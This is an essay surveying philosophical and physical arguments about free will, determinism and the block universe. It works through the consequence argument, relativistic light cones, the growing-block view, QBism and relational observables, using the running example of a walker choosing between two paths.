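David Lewis gave a different reply, based on his account of counterfactuals, or statements about what would have happened if something had been different. He accepted that if Nora had gone right in a deterministic world, a small miracle in her brain would have broken one of our laws of nature just before she turned. But she wouldn't have caused the miracle the way someone who throws a stone causes a window to break. Lewis concluded that she can do something that would require a breach of the laws, even though she can't break them herself.

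### Determination in both directions

Carl Hoefer rejects the special role that the argument gives to the past. His article *Freedom from the Inside Out* (2002) begins with an idea from the philosopher John Dupré. When someone types the letter "t", the best explanation of how an atom in their fingertip moves refers to their intention rather than the movements of the neighbouring atoms. This seems to conflict with the assumption that every event has a complete causal explanation, usually starting from earlier physical events.

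Hoefer's answer uses the symmetry of deterministic laws. The state of the world at 2:30 fixes its state this morning, just as this morning's state fixes the state at 2:30. *No Fixed Past* explains that, on Hoefer's account, no part of the block is fixed before any other, so these logical relations don't constrain Nora in advance. She can treat her choice as given and the past and future as having to fit around it. *Freedom vs. Eternalism* (Dumitrescu 2023), which raises objections to this view, reports that Hoefer thinks the free will problem comes from an unconscious belief in an objective difference between past, present and future.

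There are several difficulties. Nora's choice is only a small part of the state of the world at 2:30, so by itself it fully determines very little. Causation still seems to run one way, so the symmetry of logical determination doesn't help if the worry is that earlier events cause her choice. Treating choices as starting points may also be unattractive, since it makes them look like facts that nothing explains. And the laws are equally symmetric about a rock that falls from a cliff. We could take the rock's fall as given and work out which pasts are consistent with it, but that wouldn't put the fall under the rock's control.

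*Free Will in the Block Universe* (2007) suggests Hoefer should claim that people have widespread large-scale effects on the past. This claim would make his position more symmetric, but it conflicts with what statistical mechanics implies about records. For example, the puddles make it almost certain that it rained last night, whichever way Nora turns.

In *"Freedom from the Inside Out": Revisited*, Hoefer (2025) says that he mostly no longer believes in the block universe and now believes that time passes. He still thinks that physics is no threat to freedom, and looks for a version of his idea that works when explanation isn't fully symmetric in time. The symmetry shows that the laws give the morning no logical priority over the afternoon, but we need something else to explain why the choice is Nora's.

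### Two meanings of "the past"

In *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*, Loewer (2020) thinks that Lewis's diagnosis was on the right track but that his account of counterfactuals was defective. "The Mentaculus" is Albert and Loewer's name for their combination of the dynamical laws, the statistical postulate and the past hypothesis. On their account of control, Nora's decision makes a difference to the probabilities of large-scale future events but not of recorded past events. We can therefore distinguish two things that "the past" could mean in the consequence argument.

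| Meaning of "the past" | Do it and the laws entail that Nora goes left? | Would it have been the same if she had gone right? |
|---|---|---|
| The large-scale past, such as last night's rain | no | almost certainly |
| The exact past, down to every particle | yes, if the laws are deterministic | no |

The argument seems to need a past that entails her act and would have been the same whatever she did. Neither row describes such a past. The exact past is not independent of her decision, because in any world with the same laws where she goes right, the particle positions this morning were slightly different.

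According to *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and the Possibility of Time Travel* (2023), a defender of free will needs a theory of counterfactuals that fits with causation and the laws, and supports the belief that people can make a causal difference to the future but not to the past. Loewer's account does well by this standard if we consider only large-scale events.

Someone who accepts the consequence argument can reply that the exact past still isn't up to Nora, because she can't arrange it. But being unable to arrange a fact, in this sense, doesn't mean she is unable to arrange what that fact entails. For example, Nora can't arrange the exact position of every grain in her footprint, but she can easily make a footprint, and the grains being in those exact positions entails that there is one.

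Perhaps what matters is what she can prevent. She could have prevented that exact arrangement of grains by keeping off the sand, but she can't do anything now that would cause this morning's particles to have been elsewhere. Van Inwagen thinks it follows that she can't prevent her own left turn. His opponents think her ability to turn right is a counterexample to the rule. Neither side can settle the dispute just by insisting on its own view of her abilities.

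Loewer's reply also has a cost. As Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, points out, two statements both seem true when we hold fixed whatever Nora's choice doesn't cause:

- If she had chosen differently, nothing would have violated the laws of nature.
- If she had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.

If the laws are deterministic, standard theories have to reject at least one of two statements: that the laws would have been the same if Nora had chosen differently, and that the initial conditions would have been the same. Lewis rejects the first and Loewer the second. Gallow argues that rejecting either creates problems for theories that rely on counterfactuals, such as causal decision theory, which tells agents to choose acts for their effects. Gallow therefore proposes a theory that accepts both. Anyone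 who accepts both has to explain why they don't together imply that, if Nora had chosen differently, the same initial conditions and laws would have led to a different choice, which doesn't happen in any possible history.

### What a deliberator has to believe

Even if Nora controls what she does, her deliberation might rest on a mistake:

1. To deliberate about going to the beach or the village, Nora has to believe that she can go to either.
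2. If determinism is true, she can go to only one of them.
3. So if determinism is true, her deliberation depends on a false belief.

One reply is that deliberation requires a weaker belief than the one in the first premise. It may require only that Nora hasn't decided what to do and that nothing she knows settles it for her. In 1989 David Velleman called a version of this "epistemic freedom", because Nora can truthfully conclude either "I'll go left" or "I'll go right" when her conclusion helps to make itself true.

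Isaac Levi held that people shouldn't assign probabilities to their own options while deliberating. A bet illustrates part of the reason. Suppose Nora thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of going right, and Omar offers her a ticket for £5 that pays £100 if she does. By her estimate the ticket is worth £10, so she should buy it. But once she has bought it, she has a reason to go right, because doing so would earn her £95 after the price of the ticket. Her original estimate then no longer describes how likely she is to go right. James Joyce disagreed, and thought that deliberators can have such probabilities as long as they don't treat them as reasons for choosing.

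Ismael explains why Nora can ignore evidence about her own decision. Suppose her diary shows that she went left on nine of the last ten sunny days. An observer can use this to predict her decision. But suppose also that people who have decided on a path take the wrong one 2 per cent of the time. If Nora decides to go right, the chance that she goes right is 98 per cent, whatever the diary shows. Her decision screens off evidence that bears on her act only through that decision. She still has to take account of influences that bypass the decision, such as hunger or weakness of will.

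Critics say that this kind of openness isn't the ability to do otherwise. Suppose the path to the village is flooded around the first bend, and Nora doesn't know. She can deliberate about both paths, but she can't get to the village. John Locke gave a similar example of a man who happily stays in a room without realising he is locked in.

Derk Pereboom's account helps with these cases by also requiring a deliberator to believe that each option would come about if she chose it. This belief is false if the path is flooded, but it can be true under determinism. If Nora chose the village, she would get there, even if the laws and the exact past entail that she won't choose it.

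Critics say that the ability to *choose* the village when everything up to the choice is exactly the same is still missing. Evans distinguishes this requirement, that the agent has genuinely available alternatives, from the requirement that the agent be the source of the action. An account of deliberation does not meet either requirement on its own. But it does answer the argument as stated, because Nora can compare the paths and rely on the comparison without believing anything that determinism makes false.

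### What relativity removes from the past

Ismael disputes the first premise of the consequence argument. In special relativity, no event's past light cone contains a whole Cauchy surface, so the events in Nora's past when she stops at the fork don't entail what she does a minute later.

Going further back in time never avoids this. A year before she stops, her past light cone is a sphere one light year in radius. The past light cone of the moment a minute after she stops is, at that same time, a sphere with a radius 18 million kilometres larger, because light travels that far in a minute. Events in the shell between the two spheres can influence her during that minute but are not in her past when she stops. A hundred years before she stops, the shell is just as thick and has about 10,000 times the volume.

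Sunlight takes about 500 seconds to reach the Earth, so the light that reaches Nora 50 seconds after she stops left the Sun seven and a half minutes before she stopped, by her reckoning. But at the moment she stops, the light's departure is outside her past light cone, and for an observer moving away from the Sun at more than 90 per cent of the speed of light, it happened after she stopped. Ismael concludes that the departure is no more in her past at that moment than in her future. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller give a more dramatic example from a 1966 story by Larry Niven, in which the core of the galaxy has exploded and deadly radiation is heading for Earth, but the sky will look normal until it arrives.

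On Ismael's view, determinism for the universe as a whole is a by-product of local interactions. If two systems with the same past can differ only when something different reaches them from outside, then the universe must be deterministic, because nothing is outside it. No part of the world has to keep track of the total state to make this so.

According to a requirement formulated by the philosopher John Martin Fischer, an agent can do something at a certain time only if the agent does it in some possible world with the same laws and the same past up to that time. Ismael argues that people in a relativistic world meet this requirement, because the past of someone facing a choice is compatible with many later actions.

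The result depends on a gap between the moment of choice and the act, because the act's own past light cone is enough to fix it. In worlds that share Nora's past up to the moment she stops but differ in what she does next, the difference has to start with something that reaches her from outside, such as a burst of radiation. If the same things reach her, she makes the same choice. Her future is therefore open to interruption, but Ismael herself says that this point applies to drainage systems as much as to people. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller object that it isn't enough for freedom, and Ismael agrees, describing the argument as clearing the ground.

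It also leaves room for a revised argument that Nora's future follows from her past light cone together with whatever reaches her from outside, and that she controls neither. Ismael replies that we can't leave out the state of Nora's brain and body. Whether sunshine sends her to the beach depends on what she wants and remembers, and her deliberation regulates how much such influences affect her. Critics can point out that her brain is also a product of her past. Ismael accepts that this raises hard questions about how far people make themselves and what it takes for an action to come from them, but she thinks these are questions for philosophy rather than physics. Evans takes up one of them and argues that people are most free when they deliberately change how their own minds work.

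### A universe that closes on itself

Ismael's argument depends on the shape of spacetime, so we can test it on a different shape. In a universe whose space is a ring ten light years around and never expands, the point farthest from Nora is five light years away. Light from anything that happened more than five years ago has therefore had time to reach her, so her past light cone contains the whole ring at every moment before then. The ring at any one of those moments is a Cauchy surface, so under deterministic laws its state fixes everything she will ever do. The same is true in three dimensions if space closes on itself like the surface of a ball and doesn't expand.

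Ismael discusses such cases in a note. She accepts that Nora's past would fix her future if we also held fixed the overall shape of the universe, but she argues that the past doesn't fix that shape. She relies on a theorem that John Manchak proved in 2009, following a conjecture by David Malament. According to Ismael, it shows that the past of any event in one model of general relativity can also belong to a model with a different overall shape. For example, a universe with the same past as Nora's might later have an extra region joined to it, from which new influences could arrive. Her past would then not guarantee that the old state of the ring was a Cauchy surface.

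This seems to save the claim that past events alone don't entail her act, but it doesn't defeat the consequence argument, because Nora has no more control over the shape of the universe than over the laws. Someone who adds the shape to the premises can still conclude that things beyond her control entail what she does.

A similar repair works even in the infinite, flat spacetime of special relativity. When Nora stops at the fork, much of the state of all of space a century before her birth is not in her past. But none of it is ever in her future light cone, so nothing she does can affect it. Relativity therefore undermines the claim that a person's past fixes what they do, but not the claim that events outside their influence fix it. Loewer's reply applies to both claims, because it depends on how the exact state would have differed if she had gone right, not on whether that state lies in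 her past. It also doesn't depend on whether space is closed, which seems an odd thing for anyone's freedom to depend on.

### Looking back from the eightieth birthday

Rovelli raised a related puzzle. On her eightieth birthday, Nora's past light cone includes everything that was happening within 80 light years of her when she was born. Under deterministic laws, the exact state of that region fixes her whole life, including the turn at the fork. Yet hardly any of the region was in her past at her birth. Ismael says that a life has a future that "post-determines its own past", rather than a past that predetermines its future.

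Looking back, Nora might think that her turn was already settled while she hesitated. Ismael answers that this thought brings back a meaning of "already" that relativity doesn't allow. The distant events weren't in Nora's past when she hesitated, and they had no absolute place in time relative to that moment. Her future was open beforehand, but in retrospect it seems as if it couldn't have gone otherwise. Ismael says that the "puzzling fact remains just that" and doesn't try to explain it away.

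Her answer addresses "all along" but not the whole puzzle. The older Nora can drop the word "already" and still point out that the state of that region was never up to her. It may help to note that the region included the newborn Nora, and that the laws lead from its state to her later life only through everything she went on to think and decide.

### Possibility in a timeless description

A complete description of the block includes Nora's left turn but no right turn. It seems to leave out everything that could have happened but didn't, as well as a special present. In *On Whether the Atemporal Conception of the World Is Also Amodal*, Ismael asks whether a description with no point of view in time must also lack modality, meaning facts about what is possible or necessary. She agrees with the fatalist that history, considered from no particular moment, contains only what happens. But she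 thinks there are possibilities relative to someone inside history, just as there is a past and a future.

To show how, she adds to Hartle's robot a memory of its own life and the ability to reflect on it. The robot now distinguishes what it knows from what is true, and what it does from what merely happens. Each distinction gives rise to a kind of possibility. Something is epistemically possible for the robot if what it knows doesn't rule it out, and observation narrows down these possibilities. Something is practically possible if the robot could bring it about, and decisions narrow these down. Something can be epistemically possible without being practically possible, as when the path to the village is flooded and Nora, not knowing this, thinks she might reach the village that way.

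Ismael sees no difference in principle between using past patterns to predict the actual future and using them to choose, which involves working out the results of acts that one might never perform. A frog's brain only has to work out where its tongue should go to catch a fly, while Hamlet has to consider what would happen if he tried to kill the king and succeeded, and what would happen if he tried and failed.

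Possibility is then like nearness, which depends on where someone is. The chapel is near Nora and far from a ship at sea, and we can explain this without adding "nearness to me" to the map. Some philosophers try to account for unrealised possibilities by adding other possible worlds, or basic facts about possibility, to their picture of reality. Ismael thinks this is the same mistake as putting a moving "now" into the block. We already talk as if possibilities were relative to people and times, as when we say something was possible yesterday but isn't today, or is possible for one person but not another.

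Possibilities are still matters of fact. Nora can be wrong about whether she could reach the village, and a map of the floods could show her mistake. Ismael sees much of science as an attempt to get such facts right. Claims about causes describe what would happen if an agent intervened, and chances measure how much information about the future is available to someone at a given place and time.

The fatalist may reply by comparing history to a novel. Anna Karenina stands by the track and thinks she could turn away, but readers who know the book know that she will throw herself under the train. A complete description of history might likewise show that Nora never had an alternative. Ismael doesn't fully answer this objection, but the two cases differ in an important way. Tolstoy decided what Anna would do, and the words on the page depend on his decision. The block has no author, and what it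 contains at 2:30 depends in part on Nora's own deliberation. The complete description would include her left turn because she decided to go left.

Ismael's account relies on Lewis's view that the timeless description contains only what happens, and that laws are patterns in those events. Philosophers who think that laws govern events will say that the description must also include the laws, which distinguish possible histories from impossible ones without reference to any agent. The account also uses the idea of what an agent *could* bring about, which is itself an idea about possibility. Ismael doesn't claim to define possibility in other terms, and calls her account a non-reductive reconstruction. It explains why a robot or a person would divide the world into what they can and can't do. If governing laws exist, the timeless description contains some possibilities too, but which of them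 are open to Nora would still depend on where she is and what she can do.

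## Views that reject a finished description from outside

Ismael holds that possibilities belong to points of view inside history, and that history also has a complete timeless description. Several physicists and philosophers distrust that description. Some think it includes events that don't exist yet, and others think it would need a standpoint that nobody can occupy.

### A spacetime with a growing edge

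The cosmologist George Ellis (2022) holds in *Physical Time and Human Time* that spacetime exists only up to the present and keeps growing. He calls this an evolving block universe. When Nora is at the fork at 2:30, her walk there exists, but her arrival on the beach doesn't. An IGUS could live in an ordinary block universe or a growing one, but Ellis thinks it could have agency only in the growing one. He argues that in an ordinary block the future is already determined at every point on Nora's worldline, so her mind can make no difference to it, yet people clearly do make a difference.

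This argument assumes that a future that exists must be determined, which doesn't follow. Ellis also gives three reasons why the future is undetermined: quantum events are random, nobody can specify initial conditions exactly, and agents' decisions affect what happens. The first two count only against determinism, and the third is equally true in a block universe.

To define the edge, Ellis writes *M*(*t*) for all of spacetime up to time *t*. *M*(*t*₁) fits inside the larger *M*(*t*₂) in exactly one way that preserves all distances and durations, and this makes *M*(*t*₂) the later state of the universe. The times come from the standard model of cosmology, in which matter is spread evenly through space and becomes less dense as space expands. The points in spacetime where the density has a given value form a slice, and each slice in turn is the edge.

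Relativity provides no universal now, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a problem for the growing block. Ellis replies that special relativity treats observers like Alice and Bob equally, but it leaves out gravity. General relativity allows any choice of coordinates, but a particular universe can still have preferred slices, just as a particular coast has a direction towards the sea although the laws of physics favour no direction. On this view, Alice and Bob are both wrong about what is happening in Andromeda. The Solar System moves at about 370 kilometres a second relative to the radiation left over from the early universe. By the formula *vd/c²*, with Andromeda's distance taken more exactly as 2.5 million light years, their slices could differ from the preferred one by up to about 3,100 years.

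This answers the objection that relativity leaves no natural way to slice the universe, but it doesn't show that the universe ends at one of the slices. The rings of a felled tree also divide it naturally into years, and all the rings exist together.

The slices are also hard to define on the scale of a person. The density on Nora's coast varies from rock to air, so the edge can't follow a constant density there. It could instead lie where all matter has aged by the same amount since the universe began. But clocks run slower near a large mass, by about seven parts in ten billion at the Earth's surface. Over 4.5 billion years, surface rock would have aged about three years less than an asteroid that shared the Earth's orbit but stayed well away from it. If the edge lay at equal ages, the asteroid's last three years wouldn't exist yet, although astronomers would already have seen light that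 left it during them. The edge would have to follow an average over much larger regions, which doesn't determine exactly where the edge crosses the coast.

A defender of the ordinary block can also accept Ellis's nested regions, since the part of the block up to 2:30 fits inside the part up to 3:00 as he describes. Ellis adds that the smaller part was once all there was, a claim that goes beyond the geometry. In *Plenty to Come*, Deng (2023) reports still struggling to make sense of the growing block after working through a book-length defence of it.

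Ellis objects that a block universe has no age, whereas cosmologists have measured ours to be 13.8 billion years old. But Nora's worldline contains her at thirty and at eighty, and she has an age at each point. The universe can likewise have an age at each point, and 13.8 billion years is its age at our position.

The growing edge gives Ellis a direction of time for the whole universe, which would hold even if space later collapsed. In his account, radio waves arrive after someone sends them because no future exists from which they could travel back. But he still relies on special conditions in the early universe to explain why entropy rises, so his view doesn't replace the past hypothesis.

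*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* goes further, claiming that the physical world has only a continuing present and that past and future arise with life, because organisms store records and make predictions. One of its arguments is that the Hamiltonian, which physicists use to calculate how a system is changing at an instant, needs no past or future states. This is true of every instant, so it doesn't single out one as the present.

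### Digits that don't exist yet

Ellis's point about initial conditions concerns what people can specify. Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin, whose 2019 article on physics without determinism he cites, make a stronger claim about the world itself. In classical mechanics, a particle's position is a real number, with infinitely many decimal digits. The digits of a typical real number follow no pattern, so they contain an infinite amount of information. Gisin argues that a finite region of space can't hold that much, and concludes that the later digits don't yet have values. In his view, classical physics looks deterministic only because physicists assume that all the digits already have values.

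A simple system shows what difference this makes. Let *x* be a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each second, the system doubles *x* and drops anything before the point:

0.1011 → 0.011 → 0.11 → 0.1

Each step moves the digits one place to the left. Suppose a ball is on the left of a table when the first digit is 0 and on the right when it is 1. If *x* starts with 50 definite digits, they fix the ball's first 50 positions. The next position depends on a digit that had no value at the start, even though the rule of motion is deterministic. Many chaotic systems, such as a billiard ball bouncing off a round obstacle, magnify small differences in a similar way.

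In Del Santo and Gisin's model, each digit has a propensity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its tendency to become 1. The propensities of the early digits are already 0 or 1, and those of very distant digits are ½. The model keeps the equations of classical mechanics and changes only the meaning of the numbers in them.

The argument seems weakest in its claim about information. A particle can have an exact position without storing the digits as a computer's memory does, and nobody could read out infinitely many of them. Since every measurement has limited precision, no experiment could distinguish the two readings of the equations. Del Santo and Gisin also acknowledge that they have to explain how and when a digit becomes definite, much as quantum physicists have to explain how a measurement comes to have a single result. Even if they are right, a block universe could still contain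 the ball's 51st position.

### Whether an open future gives anyone control

Suppose such a digit decides whether Nora goes left. Nothing in the past fixes her turn, so the consequence argument no longer applies, but her thoughts about the weather don't fix it either. Ellis's growing edge has the same limitation, because it leaves the future of a radium atom as open as hers. Deng and Landsman, in *Does physics make us free?*, accept for this kind of case that Ismael was right to discuss freedom in terms of classical physics, since quantum physics would hardly change her account.

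In quantum mechanics, the Born rule gives the probability of each result of a measurement. The philosopher Ted Sider argued that if people's choices depended on quantum events, people would be "slaves to the Born rule". Kastner (2026) disputes this in *Agent Choice via Quantum Flux in Living Systems*, using the example of a bacterium that can swim left or right. The bacterium's molecules are constantly changing, and many different quantum events could produce the same movement, so its choice doesn't correspond to one measurement on one molecule. Kastner's simplest version has three molecules, three states that each could be in, and three possible measurements, which makes 27 combinations, and a real cell has vastly more. The Born rule governs how often a result occurs when the same measurement is repeated on the same state. Kastner argues that a bacterium could therefore choose to go right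 every time without breaking the rule, because it need not use the same combination twice.

However, probabilities also combine across different events. If 30 different events each give the bacterium a ½ chance of going right, the chance that it goes right all 30 times is about one in a billion. The nutrient might instead put the molecules into states that make a move to the right very likely. The run would then be unsurprising, but the nutrient and the structure of the cell would explain it, leaving no role for a separate act of will. Kastner also leaves open how a cell could sense the states of its molecules or select a measurement. The proposal therefore doesn't seem to turn chance into control. If Nora controls her turn, she does so because her reasons and perceptions guide it, and they can do this whether or not the future exists.

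### Expectations that belong to somebody

QBism, which began as "quantum Bayesianism", treats a measurement as an action that an agent takes on the world, and the outcome as that agent's experience. *QBism and the Ithaca Desiderata* (2018) defines a quantum state as the agent's own expectations about what they might experience as a result of their actions. QBism keeps the usual equations and predictions, but it doesn't treat the state as a description of the system independent of any agent's perspective.

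The Born rule's role also changes from a law of nature to a standard for making decisions, according to Fuchs (2017) in *Notwithstanding Bohr, the Reasons for QBism*. Suppose Nora is certain that one measurement on a qubit would give |0⟩. By the Born rule, she should then expect each result of a certain other measurement with probability ½. If she bets as though one of those results had a probability of 0.9, most physicists would say she was wrong about an objective chance. On Fuchs's view, her expectations are inconsistent, like those of someone who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely and dry weather 50 per cent likely.

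A thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner shows why this matters for agents. Wigner's friend measures a qubit in a sealed laboratory and sees a definite result. Wigner, outside, describes the whole laboratory by the state

(|0⟩|friend sees 0⟩ + |1⟩|friend sees 1⟩)/√2,

in which neither result has occurred rather than the other. If both descriptions are accounts of the laboratory itself, they seem to conflict. In *QBism*, the result belongs to the friend's experience, and Wigner's state consists of his expectations about what he would experience if he acted on the laboratory. *QBism, Where Next?* (2023) treats the two as equals, so the friend can also regard Wigner as a physical system outside herself. Wigner might even assign this state and then learn that the friend had decided to make no measurement. What he expects doesn't limit what she can do.

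Fuchs has opposed the block universe for many years, and gave a large collection of his letters the title *My Struggles with the Block Universe*. The letters take up the physicist John Wheeler's idea of a participatory universe, which observers help to shape. A QBist can similarly challenge the attempt to find Nora in a physical description by asking whose description it is. Omar can treat her as a system he might act on, and she can treat him the same way. But a description that included both of them and belonged to neither would be a view from outside, which QBists reject. *Autonomy all the way down* (2011) quotes Fuchs as saying, "I contemplate you as an agent when discussing your experience". When discussing his own experience, he says, he contemplates the other person as a physical system.

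The challenge seems right about who uses a description, but it doesn't follow that the description is only about its user's expectations. Omar's map of the coast belongs to him, but the lighthouse on it would still be there if he lost the map. To rule out an account that includes both walkers, a QBist has to rely on the puzzles of quantum mechanics, such as Wigner's, for which other interpretations offer other solutions.

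QBism treats agency as fundamental, so it doesn't have to fit agency into a finished description of the world. Replying to Hartle in 2014, N. David Mermin argued that QBism also settles the problem of the Now, even in classical physics. If physics starts from each person's experience, the present is included from the beginning, and a spacetime diagram is a tool people use to organise their experience.

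But the theory then explains less about agents. *Is QBism a Possible Solution to the Conceptual Problems of Quantum Mechanics?* (2019) objects that QBists have to define an agent, because on their view there is no result without one. They require experience but say that consciousness isn't necessary. They also deny that a computer programmed to use quantum mechanics would be an agent, and the only agents they recognise so far are human beings. *Autonomy all the way down* finds pressure to count many more things as agents. Fuchs treats all physical systems as autonomous, which makes them rather like agents, and on that reading even the Large Hadron Collider is one. Waegell (2026), in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, sets QBism aside because nobody proposes it as a physical theory with mechanisms that produce the data. QBists would accept that description, since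 they offer a guide for agents and not a model of the world. But explaining how a brain stores records or compares two paths still requires a model.

### Whether agents can give up the idea of becoming

*The Flow of time* (Hoerl, 2023) reaches a similar limit without changing the physics. Ismael explains the open future mainly through prediction, arguing that Nora can't settle what she will do independently of deciding it. Hoerl thinks agency depends on a simpler idea. To act, Nora must think of her footprints as something that isn't there yet and that she can bring into existence. Once she has made them, no one can undo the fact that she did, even after the tide has removed every trace. Hoerl illustrates this with John Dryden's version of an ode by Horace, in which a happy man says that not even heaven has power over the past.

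If this idea of becoming is part of seeing oneself as an agent, it is hard to dismiss as merely a matter of perspective, because judging what time is like is itself something agents do. Hoerl concludes that people can't coherently give up the belief in becoming and can't step outside their own agency to check whether it is true.

Ismael replies that people convert between perspectives in time as easily as between perspectives in space. Someone can look forward to a concert and later enjoy remembering it, and only their perspective on it differs. This seems to account for Nora's footprints too. They are absent from the sand at 2:30 and present at 3:00 because she walked there, and a block universe contains both facts. Hoerl may be right that she can't act without thinking of the footprints as still to come, but that thought is true at 2:30 without any change in the block as a whole.

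### The pendulum and the clock

Emily Adlam keeps the timeless description but changes what it contains. Suppose a film shows a pendulum and a clock, and two people label the frames differently.

| Clock | Pendulum | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | left | 1 | 2 |
| 1 second | middle | 2 | 3 |
| 2 seconds | right | 3 | 7 |

"The pendulum is on the right at label 3" is true with the first set of labels and false with the second, but "the pendulum is on the right when the clock shows 2 seconds" is true with both. Coordinates in general relativity are like these labels. We can smoothly rearrange the contents of a region relative to its coordinates, and the result will still satisfy the equations. If we counted the original and rearranged versions as different histories, the state outside the region wouldn't determine which one happened inside it. Physicists usually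 avoid this by treating them as the same history, so the only real quantities are those that the rearrangement doesn't change. These include relations such as the one between the pendulum and the clock, which physicists call relational observables.

The philosopher John Earman pointed out that a measurement of such a relation has to respond directly to the coincidence of the pendulum's position and the clock's reading. A photograph that shows both objects does this. Nobody can measure the relation by finding the position and the reading separately at the same coordinate and then comparing them, because neither the position at that coordinate nor the reading at that coordinate is a real fact by itself.

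The relations hold timelessly. Nora is at the fork when her watch shows 2:30 and on the beach when it shows 3:00, and neither fact is more real than the other. In *How do we Observe Relational Observables?*, Adlam asks why she should then experience herself as being at one time. If consciousness were passive awareness of the facts about her, it would be unclear why she isn't aware of her whole life at once. But an agent who is choosing a path has to act with the body, memories and options she has at that stage. Interference also usually keeps her from knowing her later states. Adlam therefore suggests that conscious experience may depend on relations within the brain that make up a process of deliberation. On this view, an active agent can belong to a timeless world without needing a clock outside it to fix her place in time.

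The account leaves the equations of general relativity unchanged, but it ties experience closely to agency, and it isn't clear that this is necessary. Hartle gave his robot a present without requiring it to deliberate, using facts that are also relations, such as "The newest image shows the ball at 75 centimetres when the robot's clock shows 0.5 seconds." Someone absorbed in music also seems to be located in time, without having anything to decide. Adlam could reply that a mind that only listens still belongs to a creature built for action. Her proposal also needs more work in quantum gravity, where physicists often describe the world relative to a quantum system that serves as a clock. Adlam argues that the standard descriptions of this kind don't include enough to model an agent.

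Quantum gravity may challenge the block universe in another way, since spacetime may emerge from something more basic. In *The Block Universes of Quantum Gravity*, Le Bihan (2026) separates this possibility from the question of whether everything belongs to one unified domain of existence. The basic ingredients could lack space and time and still form a single complete whole, so the emergence of spacetime wouldn't by itself make the future open.

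### A common starting point

In Natalja Deng's reading of Ismael, the finished description and the view from within don't compete. Philosophers of time usually have to choose between the A-theory, on which the present is objectively special, and the B-theory, also called the block universe view. According to Deng, Ismael goes back to a stage before this choice. That stage consists of "pre-A", the sequence of momentary perspectives in Ismael's account of experienced time, and "pre-B", whatever stays the same across those perspectives.

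Both halves come from the same experience. People compare what they see at different times and places, and separate what depends on the viewer from what doesn't. They concentrate on the part that depends on the viewer when they make decisions, and on the rest when they do physics. Ismael accepts this reading and says that neither half is complete without the other.

Ellis denies the block by removing events from it, since he thinks that Nora's arrival doesn't exist at 2:30. Deng's reading keeps all the events and rejects only the further idea that the timeless description stands on its own and shows what time is really like, and that the view from within must therefore be an illusion. The physics stays the same, and Nora's deliberation is still both something she does and part of what happens.

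In *On moving past the ABCs*, Deng argues that Callender wavers between rejecting the debate over the A-theory and the B-theory and taking the B-theory's side in it. The two positions conflict, just as someone who thinks that "God exists" makes no claim can't also be an atheist, because an atheist thinks the claim is false. Ismael seems to face a similar choice. She accepts that the block universe, considered from outside, simply is, which sounds like the B-theory. But she also says that the universe is incomplete for agents inside it and that the view from outside is "not autonomous".

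Ismael's reason for the second statement is that the events in the block include the thoughts and decisions of creatures with points of view. But this makes the block depend on those creatures only as a whole depends on its parts. A description of the block should therefore include them, and one that does is not incomplete. People may also have arrived at the timeless description by comparing their experiences, but that doesn't make the block itself depend on those experiences. Most of the history that physics describes took place before anyone had a view of it.

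At the end of her commentary, Deng also asks whether self-reference does more than locate agents' thoughts in spacetime and remind us that the thoughts are ours. Ismael admits she has no very sharp answer, and says that interpreting the sense of an open future falls somewhere between describing it and explaining what it means. If self-reference does only those two things, Ismael's position is compatible with an ordinary block universe, and her objection is to the habit of using the block to correct people who think they have something to decide.
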